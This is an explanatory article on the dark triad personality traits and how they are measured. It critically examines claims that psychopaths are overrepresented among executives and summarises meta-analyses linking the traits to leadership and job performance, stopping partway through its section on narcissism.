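# Dark triad traits and the rise to executive and political office

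## What are the dark triad traits, and how are they measured?

The dark triad consists of three personality traits, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Psychologists study them together because they overlap. People high in any of the three tend to pursue their own interests at other people's expense and feel little guilt about it. People have these traits to varying degrees, and most of the research covered here studies students, employees and other ordinary people rather than prisoners or patients. The name dates from 2002, and much of the research since then has been about the workplace, particularly bosses.

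That interest comes from a common belief that ruthless people rise in both companies and governments. *Snakes in Suits*, a popular 2006 book by the psychologists Paul Babiak and Robert Hare, brought the corporate version to a wide audience. People also ask whether an artificial intelligence without scruples would have the same advantage. The belief is hard to test because "ruthless" and "rise" can each mean several things.

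### Where the three ideas came from

Machiavellianism is a cynical view of people combined with a readiness to manipulate them for gain. For example, a Machiavellian department head might praise a rival's project in public, quietly keep a list of its missed deadlines, and send the list to the board in the week of the promotion round. The social psychologist Richard Christie developed the idea by picking statements out of Machiavelli's writings and asking people how far they agreed. Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, report that people differed reliably in their answers, and that those who agreed more were more likely to behave coldly and manipulatively, both in the laboratory and outside it. Christie and Florence Geis summarized the work in a 1970 book. However, agreeing with the statements shows only a willingness to manipulate. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues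 (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, point out that people who are willing to manipulate others are not always able to, and that Machiavellians think they are better at handling people than their emotional intelligence warrants.

Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with entitlement and a wish for admiration. A narcissistic sales director, for example, presents the team's figures as a personal triumph and takes a mild question about them as an insult. In 1979 Robert Raskin and Calvin Hall turned the description of narcissistic personality disorder in the American psychiatric diagnostic manual into questions that ordinary students could answer. Psychologists now separate a grandiose form, which is associated with being outgoing, from a vulnerable form, which is associated with anxiety and shame. Schyns, Braun and Wisse (2019), in *Dark Personalities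 in the Workplace*, note that researchers who study organisations have mostly used "narcissism" to mean the grandiose form, and the word on its own has that meaning below.

Psychopathy combines callousness and shallow emotion with impulsive or antisocial conduct. An example is a manager who promises a client an impossible delivery date, collects the bonus, lets a junior colleague take the blame, and feels nothing about it. The modern concept goes back to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) listed 16 features of the psychopaths he had treated. *The Dark Triad and Workplace Behavior* (LeBreton, Shiverdecker and Grimaldi, 2018) describes how Hare based a checklist on that list.

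Cleckley and Hare described psychopaths somewhat differently, though. Cleckley thought that low anxiety was central and denied that psychopaths were impulsive. Lilienfeld and Andrews (1996) observed in *Development and Preliminary Validation of a Self-Report Measure of Psychopathic Personality Traits* that Hare's checklist has no item for low anxiety but does have one for impulsivity. This disagreement continues in the debate over whether boldness (fearlessness, social confidence and calm under pressure) is part of psychopathy at all. The debate matters a lot for questions about leadership, because boldness is the proposed component that sounds most useful in a boss.

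The traits also differ in time horizon. Schyns and colleagues describe Machiavellians as strategic, while psychopaths tend to pursue short-term goals and instant gratification. Careers last decades, so the two groups probably fare differently in them.

### A diagnosis and a score

Psychiatrists diagnose a personality disorder as present or absent, while researchers use questionnaires that give everyone a score. LeBreton and colleagues hold that clinical and "subclinical" cases involve the same kind of behaviour and differ only in degree. In their view, the behaviour in a clinical case affects work, family and friendships, while the subclinical version is weaker and less frequent. Psychologists have seldom studied Machiavellianism in a clinical setting, unlike the other two traits.

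Even for psychopathy, the cut-off score is a convention. Hare and Neumann (2009), in *Psychopathy*, accept that scores on Hare's checklist lie along a dimension, and they compare "psychopath" to terms like "obese" or "hypertensive", which describe people at the high end of a scale. The usual cut-off is 30 points out of 40, but some European studies use 25, so the same person could count as a psychopath in one study but not in another. Psychopathy also differs from antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based mainly on a record of antisocial acts. Most people above the psychopathy cut-off also qualify for that diagnosis, but many people with the diagnosis score below the cut-off.

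Workplace researchers stick to subclinical measures partly for legal reasons. LeBreton and colleagues warn that an American employer who screens applicants with a clinical test may violate disability law, because courts may treat the test as a medical examination before a job offer. When workplace researchers report that a group of managers is "high in psychopathy", they usually mean that the managers or their colleagues agreed with certain statements about the managers, not that the managers were diagnosed with a disorder.

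### The main instruments

Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) is the most widely accepted measure of psychopathy. A trained rater, not the person being assessed, scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2 after an interview and a review of the case file. Some items concern character, such as glib charm, grandiosity, pathological lying and lack of remorse. Others concern lifestyle, such as impulsivity and living off other people, and several concern offending, including juvenile delinquency and revocation of conditional release. Hare designed the checklist for settings that keep such files, especially prisons. An executive with a clean record, who scores zero on juvenile delinquency, revoked release and criminal versatility, can score at most 34 out of 40.

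Lilienfeld and Andrews wanted a measure for people outside prison and built the Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI) over three rounds of testing on students in Minnesota. They left out questions about antisocial acts and phrased the rest so that agreeing would sound fairly normal. People mark each statement on a four-step scale from false to true. The statements fall into eight groups:

- Machiavellian Egocentricity, for example putting one's own interests before anyone else's
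- Social Potency, such as charming people out of being annoyed
- Coldheartedness, which includes never having had a painful crush
- Carefree Nonplanfulness, or making the same mistakes again and again
- Fearlessness, for instance about parachute jumps
- Blame Externalization, the feeling that others withhold due credit
- Impulsive Nonconformity, as in needling authority figures for fun
- Stress Immunity, meaning calm where other people would panic

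They also included ten bizarre statements, such as one about seeing large red rectangles when under stress, to catch people who answered at random. Between 3% and 6% of the students failed that check in each round. A revised version with 154 items is now widely used. According to Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues (2014), in *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, researchers usually combine Social Potency, Fearlessness and Stress Immunity into "fearless dominance", another name for boldness. They combine four other groups into "self-centered impulsivity" and keep Coldheartedness separate.

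The standard measure of narcissism is the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), which Raskin and Hall began. It has 40 pairs of statements, and people choose the statement in each pair that fits them better. Several pairs overlap with what leadership researchers want to predict. In the short form *NPI 13*, one pair contrasts "I am a born leader" with the view that leadership takes a long time to develop, and another contrasts a strong will to power with a lack of interest in it. So people who want to lead and think they do it well score higher on narcissism for saying so, and part of any link between narcissism scores and leading comes from the wording. Ames et al. (2006) dropped items of this sort, including one about being a good leader, when they chose 16 pairs for a shorter version. They regarded confidence in one's own leadership as related to narcissism but distinct from it.

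In Christie and Geis's Mach-IV, people rate how much they agree with 20 statements. O'Boyle and colleagues group its content into three beliefs: that manipulation works, that people are vicious underneath, and that expediency comes before principle. A typical item is "it is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there". An honest person who has worked in a corrupt firm might agree with that simply because it matches their experience.

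Researchers short of time often use the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire of 27 statements, nine for each trait. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "It's true that I can be mean to others". Because the scale is short, it covers less of each trait. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), who used it in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, note that its narcissism section mostly measures grandiosity and an air of authority, and misses the aggressive, exploitative side.

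All of these measures except the PCL-R normally depend on what people are willing to say about themselves. Hare and Neumann find that self-report scales agree only moderately with the PCL-R, and think they are weak at measuring the interpersonal and emotional features, which matter most in an office.

### How large is a correlation?

Nearly every finding in this field is a correlation, written *r*, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. An *r* of 0 means the two have no straight-line relationship, and an *r* of 1 means that either can be predicted exactly from the other. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common. If both measures follow a bell curve, *r* can also be converted into a more intuitive number, the chance that a person in the upper half on a trait is also in the upper half on the outcome. That chance is 1/2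 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which gives the following values.

| *r* | Variation in common | Chance of being in the upper half on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

As an everyday example of a correlation near the bottom of the table, Horsten and colleagues cite foot length and body weight, which correlate at 0.82 in men and 0.76 in women. A correlation of 0.1 is small by comparison and useless for judging one applicant, but it can still have a visible effect among the most successful people. If a trait correlated at 0.1 with career success, the most successful 1% of people would on average be at about the 60th percentile on the trait. That difference is noticeable, but far too small to imply that most top executives are psychopaths.

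Published correlations also come in two versions, raw and corrected. Random error in questionnaires shrinks correlations, so researchers often divide the raw figure by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities (how consistently people answer the items within each scale, with 1 as perfect). For example, Paulhus and Williams measured all three traits in 245 students because other psychologists had begun to suspect that the triad was a single trait. The raw correlations ran from 0.25 to 0.50, with the highest between narcissism and psychopathy. Those two scales had reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.79, so the corrected correlation is 0.61. This is still well below 1, and they concluded that the traits overlap but are distinct.

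The parts of a single trait can also be only weakly related. In Lilienfeld and Andrews's student data, Coldheartedness correlated at -0.08 with Social Potency, and Machiavellian Egocentricity at -0.13 with Stress Immunity. Charming students were no colder than others, and selfish students were, if anything, slightly less calm. Two people can therefore get the same total score on this inventory with very different personalities, so if the total predicts promotion, it doesn't show which part of the trait is responsible.

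### Other names for the same ground

Psychologists disagree about whether the triad is the best way to classify unpleasant behaviour. One alternative is to describe it using only the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality dimensions (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Paulhus and Williams found that agreeableness was the only one of the five that correlated with all three traits, at -0.36 for narcissism, -0.47 for Machiavellianism and -0.25 for psychopathy. Disagreeable people are quarrelsome, cold, selfish and deceitful, which covers much of what people usually mean by "ruthless".

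But the three traits differ in other ways that could matter for a career. Narcissists and psychopaths in the sample also tended to be outgoing (correlations of 0.42 and 0.34), while Machiavellians did not. Machiavellians and psychopaths tended to be less conscientious, while narcissists were about average. Narcissists also claimed more often to recognise people and things that the researchers had made up. A study that measured only disagreeableness would group outgoing narcissists with less conscientious Machiavellians.

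Another rival comes from the HEXACO model, which has six personality dimensions instead of five. The sixth is honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People who score low on it flatter others to get favours, would cheat if they could get away with it, and feel entitled to privileges. Horsten and colleagues report earlier work in which low honesty-humility shared up to 90% of its variance with what the three dark traits have in common. Some psychologists have concluded from such results that the triad is largely redundant.

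Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler prefer a single dark factor, D. They define it as the tendency to maximise one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or enjoying the harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. They liken D to general intelligence. Just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, spiteful people also tend to be callous, entitled and deceitful.

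In four studies with more than 2,500 people, Horsten and colleagues found that D and low honesty-humility shared about 66% of their variance, a correlation of roughly 0.8. They argue that strongly correlated things can still be different, as with foot length and body weight, which are about as closely related. D better predicted a range of dark traits almost four years later and was more closely related to distrust and lack of empathy. Low honesty-humility better predicted pretentiousness.

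That last difference may be the most interesting one for the study of power. Low honesty-humility centres on wealth, status and display, which is close to wanting high office. D also includes spite, such as paying to see a disliked classmate fail an exam, which seems unlikely to help anyone's career.

### What it means to "rise"

The claim that ruthless people get to the top can refer to four outcomes: wanting a leading position, being chosen for it, keeping it, and doing the job well. Psychologists call the second outcome leadership emergence, which covers both holding a position and striking others as fit for one. Leadership effectiveness is how well a person performs once in charge, judged by ratings or results.

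A trait can help with one of these and have no effect on another, or even harm it. Schyns and colleagues review evidence of this for narcissism. Narcissists strive for leading positions, and peers who do not know them well tend to see them as leaders. As peers get to know them better, their views become less favorable and eventually negative. Narcissistic leaders rate their own effectiveness highly, but other people's ratings of their effectiveness are not linked to narcissism.

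The easiest mistake to make is probably confusing wanting a position with being chosen for it. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are high in a dark trait. One in five of those 100 applies for management, compared with one in ten of the others, and the firm picks managers from the applicants at random. On average, about 18% of the new managers will be high in the trait, although only 10% of the staff are. The difference comes entirely from their higher application rate, because the random selection gave them no advantage.

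Studies often cannot separate wanting a leadership position from getting it, keeping it or doing it well. Lilienfeld and colleagues asked readers of *Scientific American Mind* whether they had ever held a position in management, a category that included heading a group project; 2,148 had and 1,239 had not. A yes shows that the person was willing to lead and was given the chance, but not how long they held the position or how well they did. The same paper describes an earlier analysis of the 42 US presidents up to George W. Bush, in which higher estimates of boldness, drawn from biographers' ratings, were associated with higher marks for leadership and crisis management. Because all 42 had already reached the office, that result concerns how well they did the job and cannot show what got them there.

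## Are there more psychopaths among executives than in the population?

Popular accounts of psychopaths in business rely mostly on two figures, one boss in 25 and one in five. Each comes from a single study, and neither was a survey of chief executives. The first suggests that psychopaths are more common among managers than in the general population, though this is very uncertain. The second mostly reflects the questionnaire and cut-off used.

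The idea was famous before anyone had much data. According to *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), Hare told a journalist at a Canadian Police Association meeting in 2002, "Not all psychopaths are in prison. Some are in the Boardroom." The international press picked up the remark within days.

### Where "one in 25" comes from

The same paper reports the first sizeable study of the question. Babiak was a consultant to seven US companies, which had from 150 to more than 40,000 employees. He assessed 203 people whom the companies had picked for management development programmes. Their average age was 46, and 78% were men. Only 21 were chief executives, presidents or division presidents, while 51 were vice presidents and 45 did not manage anyone.

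Babiak scored all 203 on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised himself. He drew on interviews, personnel files, his own observations at work, and conversations with each person's bosses, peers and subordinates, sometimes over as long as two years. He went over some of the scores with Hare, but there was no second rater. He left out two items that did not apply to these people, revoked conditional release and criminal versatility, and scaled the other 18 up to the usual 40 points.

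Four in five people scored 3 or less, and the average was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders. Eight people (3.9%) reached the usual cut-off of 30, and nine (4.4%) reached the lower cut-off of 25. Both figures are close to "one in 25", which may be why later accounts disagree about the cut-off and the count.

The scaling is standard procedure, but it turns 27 points out of a possible 36 into a score of 30. Judging by the scores in the paper, only three of the eight would have reached 30 if Babiak had counted the two missing items as zero.

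The estimate also rests on only eight people. Even if the 203 had been a random sample of managers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. They were not a random sample, since few companies allow this kind of research. The paper also acknowledges that a single rater may be biased, and this rater had co-written *Snakes in Suits*.

### Compared with whom?

Newspapers compared the 4% with a rate of 1% in the general population and concluded that bosses were four times as likely to be psychopaths. Babiak and colleagues instead compared their corporate sample with a community sample of 514 American adults, whom other researchers had assessed with a shorter, 12-item version of the checklist. After converting their own scores to that version's scale, they report that 3% of the corporate sample and 0.2% of the community sample reached the equivalent of the 30-point cut-off. At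 a lower cut-off for "possible" psychopathy, the figures are 5.9% and 1.2%.

Those ratios rest on small counts, about six people against one for the first and about twelve against six for the second. The 3% is also slightly odd, because by the paper's own conversion all eight people with 30 points or more should have passed the higher cut-off, which would make it 3.9%.

The two samples also differed in sex ratio. Only 38% of the community sample were men. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled the studies that reported on men and women separately and estimated rates of 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women. If those rates held in both samples, the difference in sex ratio alone would make psychopathy about 1.4 times as common in the corporate group, which would explain some of the gap but not most of it.

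On average, the corporate sample scored slightly lower than the community sample, at 2.17 against 2.67 on the 24-point scale, so the study does not suggest that managers are generally ruthless. If there was an excess of psychopaths, it consisted of a handful of people with extreme scores.

### Charming, but hard to work with

The companies also had ratings of 140 participants on several skills and formal appraisals of 130. Five to ten colleagues, usually chosen by the participant, had anonymously rated each person's skills, and the participant's immediate boss had normally done the appraisal. The table shows how these ratings correlated with the total psychopathy score.

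| Rating | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | -0.41 |
| Management style | -0.49 |
| Being a team player | -0.71 |

Babiak and colleagues grouped the first three ratings as "charisma/presentation style" and the last three as "responsibility/performance". People with higher psychopathy scores came across as more charismatic, but their bosses thought they performed worse and their colleagues found them hard to work with. Colleagues rated the nine people with scores of 25 or more above the rest on communication, but below the rest on everything else, including the other two charisma ratings, creativity and strategic thinking.

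The strongest of these correlations may be too high. Babiak collected the ratings separately from his own scores, but he had talked to the bosses and colleagues of the people he scored. A colleague who resented a selfish manager could have raised the manager's psychopathy score in conversation and lowered the teamwork rating on the form.

Psychopathy was almost unrelated to rank (*r* = 0.02), which is more relevant to the question of who rises. It also did not predict whether a company considered someone a "high potential" candidate. Some summaries get the result on rank wrong. For example, Fradera (2013), in *Workplace psychopathy*, writes that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. The original paper gives the positions of seven of the nine highest scorers, none of whom was a chief executive: two vice presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors, and one in another management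 post.

Babiak and colleagues conclude that a high level of psychopathic traits does not necessarily stop people from advancing, even when they have bad appraisals. During the study, the companies dismissed two participants for poor performance, neither of whom had a high psychopathy score. The companies put two high scorers on probation instead, and both took legal action against their employers. These cases are striking, but they involve only four people.

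The press reported the one-in-25 figure less carefully. The Association for Psychological Science's website preserves the Daily Mail's 2011 headline, *One in 25 bosses 'is a psychopath'*. The Express Tribune tied the figure to a BBC documentary and described a 111-point questionnaire, although the published study used the 20-item checklist. Mediaite's *Psychological Study Finds That One In Four Bosses Are Secretly Psychopaths* misreported one in 25 as 25%.

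### Where "one in five" comes from

The larger figure comes from a September 2016 press release by the Australian Psychological Society, *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*. It reported that 21% of 261 supply-chain management professionals had "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits, a share comparable to that in prisons. Nathan Brooks, a forensic psychologist then completing a doctorate at Bond University in Australia, presented the work. He made the same claim in The New Daily's *The office psychopath is more common than we thought* (2016).

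News reports soon described the supply-chain professionals as chief executives. CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* said psychopaths were in prison and "the CEO office", while The Independent wrote about one in five "corporate bosses". Accounts also differ on which country the 261 participants came from. CBS called them senior American executives, but Sanz-García and colleagues list them as members of an Australian organisation.

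A retraction then added to the confusion. A week after the headlines, Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, published a review article on psychopathic traits in "high functioning populations" in *Crime Psychology Review*. The article's retraction notice is dated 16 June 2017, but the retraction is easy to misdate, because Retraction Watch reported it in January 2018 and, according to SafetyLit, the journal printed the retracted article in its 2018 volume.

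The retraction notice gives no reason beyond a request from the authors and their university. Fritzon told Retraction Watch that she had paraphrased sentences from another student's thesis that she had examined, believing they came from Brooks's draft. The other student's university complained, and Bond University's investigation recommended retraction. Fritzon blamed her own carelessness and said Brooks had done nothing wrong.

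The article that the journal retracted over copied text was a review, not the report of the survey. Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues had published the survey separately in 2016 as a book chapter, *Problem personalities in the workplace*. Brooks's thesis, *Understanding the Manifestation of Psychopathic Personality Characteristics Across Populations* (2017), lists the chapter and the review as separate publications. The review apparently repeated the one-in-five figure, but the retraction is no reason to distrust the survey's data.

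The better reason to doubt the 21% figure is how the survey measured psychopathy. The 261 participants filled in the revised Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a self-report questionnaire, and the researchers counted anyone who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the test's average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 6.7% of ordinary people pass that cut-off, so 21% is about three times the expected rate, not twenty times, as a comparison with "one in 100" implies. The one in 100 and the prison figures come from Hare's checklist, a different instrument with a much stricter cut-off.

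Brooks's thesis includes a more direct check, because he gave the same inventory to three other groups and applied the same cut-off. Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues (2020), in *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy*, report the results:

- 18.3% of 115 people from the community passed it
- 11.7% of 60 business people and business students
- 9.1% of 44 offenders on probation or parole

These samples are too small to show that business people are less psychopathic than other people. But a cut-off that picks out twice as many ordinary people as offenders clearly does not identify what most readers of the headlines understood by "psychopath". The researchers have since quoted different ranges for the business world, 3% to 12% in one chapter of *Corporate Psychopathy* (Fritzon, Brooks and Croom, 2020) and 4% to 20% in another.

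Pooling the studies does not help much. Sanz-García and colleagues found an average rate of 12.9% in organisations and 1.9% in community samples, and the difference remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the type of instrument. However, the 12.9% comes from only three studies: Babiak's, the supply-chain survey, and one of an Australian advertising agency where almost half the participants were low-level employees. Its margin of error runs from 3% to 25%. University students also had a higher rate than the community samples, at 8.1%, but that is not taken as evidence that psychopathy helps people get to university.

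Even the community rate depends on how psychopathy is measured. Across all the samples, it was 1.2% with Hare's checklist and its variants and 5.4% with other measures. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, translated several definitions of psychopathy into Big Five traits and estimated a rate of about 0.55%. Comparing executives with the population requires the same instrument and the same cut-off for both groups, and popular claims that executives are "so many times" as likely to be psychopaths seldom meet either requirement.

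### Senior managers and Dutton's professions

Another often-cited study, published by Belinda Board and Katarina Fritzon in 2005, compared a small group of senior business managers with psychiatric patients and offenders. According to Brooks and colleagues, the managers showed elevated histrionic (attention-seeking), narcissistic and obsessive-compulsive (rigid and perfectionist) traits. Rigidity and perfectionism are far from the impulsiveness of a typical psychopath. Fradera, summarising a review by Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld, adds that the scales were not designed to measure psychopathy and were not well validated. Because the study compared managers with patients and offenders, it cannot show how managers differ from the general population.

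The other is a list of professions by the psychologist Kevin Dutton, who wrote *The Wisdom of Psychopaths*. As Sanz-García and colleagues describe it, he put a self-report psychopathy scale online, and 5,400 people answered it and gave their occupation. Chief executives had the highest scores, followed by lawyers, people in radio or television, salespeople, surgeons, journalists, priests, police officers, chefs and civil servants. The ten lowest-scoring occupations included nurses, teachers, accountants and doctors.

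The list ranks occupations by their level of psychopathic traits, so it doesn't show how many psychopaths work in each. It also doesn't show how large the differences are, and the top occupation could lead by only a point or two. The respondents chose to take part and reported their own jobs. With so many occupations among 5,400 people, there were probably few chief executives. Occupations with more power don't consistently rank higher, since chefs and priests are in the top ten.

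Selection also affects the magazine survey by Lilienfeld and colleagues described earlier, in which people with management experience scored somewhat higher. Jarrett (2014) notes in *Managers, conservatives, Europeans and the non-religious show higher levels of psychopathic traits* that the invitation to take part appeared next to extracts from Dutton's book. Readers, particularly managers, may have been more willing to admit to psychopathic traits when they had just learned that these can be an advantage.

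### What a small correlation does at the extremes

Could a weak relationship between psychopathy and leadership produce a figure like one in 25? Suppose psychopathy follows a bell curve and 1% of non-leaders are above the cut-off, which puts the cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Suppose also that leaders have the same spread of scores but a slightly higher average. If *p* is the proportion of leaders in the sample, a correlation of *r* between psychopathy and being a leader implies a gap between the two averages of

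*d* = *r* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²))

standard deviations. When half the sample are leaders and *r* is 0.07, roughly the pooled figure discussed in the next section, the gap is 0.14. Leaders then need to be only 2.19 standard deviations above their own average to pass the cut-off, and about 1.4% of them do. For 4% to pass, *r* would have to be about 0.28.

| Leaders in the sample | Leaders above the cut-off if *r* = 0.07 | *r* needed for 4% |
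|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 5.3% | 0.06 |

A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome shrinks as the "yes" becomes rarer, even if the gap between the two groups stays the same. The gap of 0.14 standard deviations that gives a correlation of 0.07 in an evenly split sample gives one of only 0.014 when leaders are 1% of the sample. At that share, a correlation of 0.07 requires a gap of 0.71 standard deviations, five times as large. The bottom row therefore does not show that a tiny correlation is enough when leaders are rare, and one cannot apply a correlation from a study of ordinary managers to chief executives in this way.

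Success is better treated as a scale with many levels. If psychopathy correlated at 0.07 with success, and 1% of the population scored above the cut-off for psychopathy, about 1.6% of the most successful 1% would score above it. For that share to reach 4%, the correlation would have to be about 0.23.

A shifted bell curve cannot explain Babiak's data, because the corporate sample had a lower average score than the community sample but more people with extremely high scores. Either a few very psychopathic people get into management in a way that has little to do with how the trait affects everyone else, or the extreme scores partly result from the sample and the rater.

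### Why an excess would not show that psychopathy helps

Even if a better study found that 4% of executives and 1% of comparable people were psychopaths, the difference could have arisen without psychopathy helping anyone get promoted. Psychopathic people may apply for powerful jobs more often, as in the earlier example of the firm with 1,000 employees. Power may also change people's personalities after they get the job. And men, who score higher on psychopathy on average, may hold more of the top jobs for unrelated reasons.

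The excess could also come from boldness alone, since the total score combines boldness with callousness. In Brooks's comparison, the business sample scored highest on fearless dominance, but the three groups did not differ in coldheartedness.

A small study of the New York financial industry found a similar split. According to Brooks and colleagues, Howe, Falkenbach and Massey tested 55 people in 2014, and four of them (7.3%) scored at least two standard deviations above the psychopathy inventory's average, compared with the 2.3% expected in a normal distribution. Total psychopathy was unrelated to rank in the company. People earning between $100,000 and $200,000 scored higher on fearless dominance than those earning less or more.

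Babiak also found no link with rank, but everyone in his sample had already been selected for development. Psychopathic traits could have helped some of them get that far, for instance by making them impressive in job interviews, but made no difference afterwards. His study could not detect this because it did not include the people the companies had passed over.

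## What do the pooled studies show about each trait and leadership at work?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually by averaging their correlations and giving larger samples more weight. The average is more precise than any single result, but it keeps any faults the studies share.

The average correlations with leadership and job performance are small for all three traits. Psychopathic people are very slightly more likely than others to become leaders. Narcissistic people more often strike others as leaders, apparently because they are outgoing. Little research has tested whether Machiavellians rise to leadership. None of the traits makes people clearly better at their jobs, and the largest correlations are with misconduct.

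### Job performance and misconduct

The meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues covers all three traits but looks at work in general, not specifically at leadership. It draws on 245 samples with 43,907 people, from research published between 1951 and 2011. They accepted either objective results, such as sales, or ratings by a supervisor, colleague or subordinate as measures of job performance. Misconduct, which they call "counterproductive work behavior", ranged from theft and bullying to unexcused absence.

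The table shows the raw average correlations with their 95% intervals (the range in which the true average plausibly lies), then the averages corrected for unreliable measurement.

| Trait and outcome | Samples | People | Raw *r* (95% interval) | Corrected *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy and performance | 68 | 10,227 | -0.08 (-0.11 to -0.05) | -0.10 |
| Narcissism and performance | 18 | 3,124 | -0.02 (-0.06 to 0.02) | -0.03 |
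| Machiavellianism and performance | 57 | 9,297 | -0.06 (-0.09 to -0.02) | -0.07 |
| Psychopathy and misconduct | 27 | 6,058 | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) | 0.07 |
| Narcissism and misconduct | 9 | 2,708 | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.51) | 0.43 |
| Machiavellianism and misconduct | 13 | 2,546 | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29) | 0.25 |

People high in psychopathy or Machiavellianism did slightly worse at work, and narcissists did about as well as anyone else. Together, the three traits account for about 1% of the variation in performance, so knowing an applicant's scores would barely help an employer predict how well that person would do.

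The correlations with misconduct are harder to interpret. O'Boyle and colleagues point out that some dark-trait questionnaires include questions about arrests and fights, which may also appear on misconduct scales, and this overlap would inflate the correlation. Yet psychopathy, the trait most closely associated with crime, has the weakest correlation with misconduct in the table.

The choice of samples may explain this. Of the 146 samples with data on performance or misconduct, 60 came from law enforcement and only 11 from managerial settings, so the psychopathy figures describe police officers better than executives. The usual measure of psychopathy was a scale from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, an old clinical questionnaire. Scores on that scale varied only 77% as much as in the group its publishers used to standardise it, and a narrow range of scores tends to shrink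 correlations.

O'Boyle and colleagues also found that in jobs with authority, narcissists performed worse and psychopathy had a weaker link with misconduct. But these jobs included police and prison officers as well as managers, and the researchers warn against concluding that psychopaths in authority are productive.

### Psychopathy

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) examined leadership directly, using 92 independent samples. The pooled correlation between psychopathy and leadership emergence was only about 0.07, the figure used in the previous section's calculations. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half on psychopathy has about a 52% chance of being in the upper half on leadership emergence.

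Leaders with psychopathic tendencies were also slightly less effective. These tendencies had a more clearly negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire people with a shared goal and give each of them individual attention. Landay and Harms reported in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that employees "really, really disliked" such leaders. Credé said in a press release from Iowa State University (2018) that there was "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths".

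Among men, psychopathy had weak positive correlations with leadership emergence and effectiveness. Among women, it was largely unrelated to emergence and was associated with lower effectiveness. Harms called this difference a gender bias and said men "are getting away with it."

That explanation is plausible, but the correlations alone do not establish it, because a man and a woman with the same score may behave differently at work. According to Iowa State University, the effectiveness measures included ratings by supervisors, peers, subordinates and the leaders themselves. If psychopathic men rate themselves more generously than psychopathic women do, that could explain part of the gap. However, Landay and colleagues report that splitting the studies by method did not change the main results.

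Men score higher on psychopathy and hold more leading positions, which may explain part of the overall correlation of 0.07 between psychopathy and leadership. It does not explain all of it, because the correlation was still weakly positive among men alone.

Landay and colleagues also found small curved relationships between psychopathic tendencies and all three leadership outcomes. In their SPSP article, Landay and Harms suggest that leaders may be most effective with a level of these tendencies that is neither too high nor too low. They argue that too much makes leaders reckless and nasty, while those with too little may lack the boldness to make hard decisions in uncertain times.

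However, the total score combines boldness with callousness, so the curve may show only that boldness is useful, and a little callousness may add nothing.

In *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, Roth and Klehe (2025) pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people and concluded that psychopathy substantially reduces task performance and voluntary help beyond the job description, and increases misconduct. They contrast this with the earlier results of O'Boyle and colleagues, which were statistically significant but weak. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier work relied on police samples and a clinical scale.

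The harm was mostly greater for secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and reckless side, than for primary psychopathy, the cold and manipulative side. A callous person with good self-control might therefore do less damage to their own career than an impulsive one. The harm also varied with employees' age, time in the organisation and level in the hierarchy. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* reports that the meta-analysis provides only associations, so it does not establish that psychopathy causes the harm.

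If psychopathic employees tend to perform worse but are slightly more likely to lead, good work probably doesn't explain their promotions. They may apply more often, impress the people who decide on promotions, or work for employers who give little weight to performance. Landay suggested in the Iowa State release that companies ask a candidate's peers and subordinates as well as supervisors, instead of promoting people based on their quarterly numbers.

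### Narcissism

The link with leadership emergence is stronger for narcissism. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a raw correlation of 0.12 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.15), or 0.16 after correction. Journals' preference for positive results does not seem to explain the link, because the corrected correlation was 0.17 in published papers and 0.14 in dissertations, test manuals and other unpublished work.

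But these studies measured "emergence" by people's opinions of someone, not by promotions. People rated the person's leadership potential, said whether they preferred that person as a leader, or rated them as a leader after an assessment exercise or a discussion in a group with no appointed leader. Twelve of the 18 samples consisted of undergraduates, for whom the corrected correlation was 0.17, compared with 0.12 for working adults. The correlation was also lower when the raters had known the person for at least a week (0.09 against 0.18), which fits with other evidence that narcissists' good first impressions fade.

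Grijalva and colleagues then asked whether narcissists stand out simply because they are outgoing. They used three corrected correlations:

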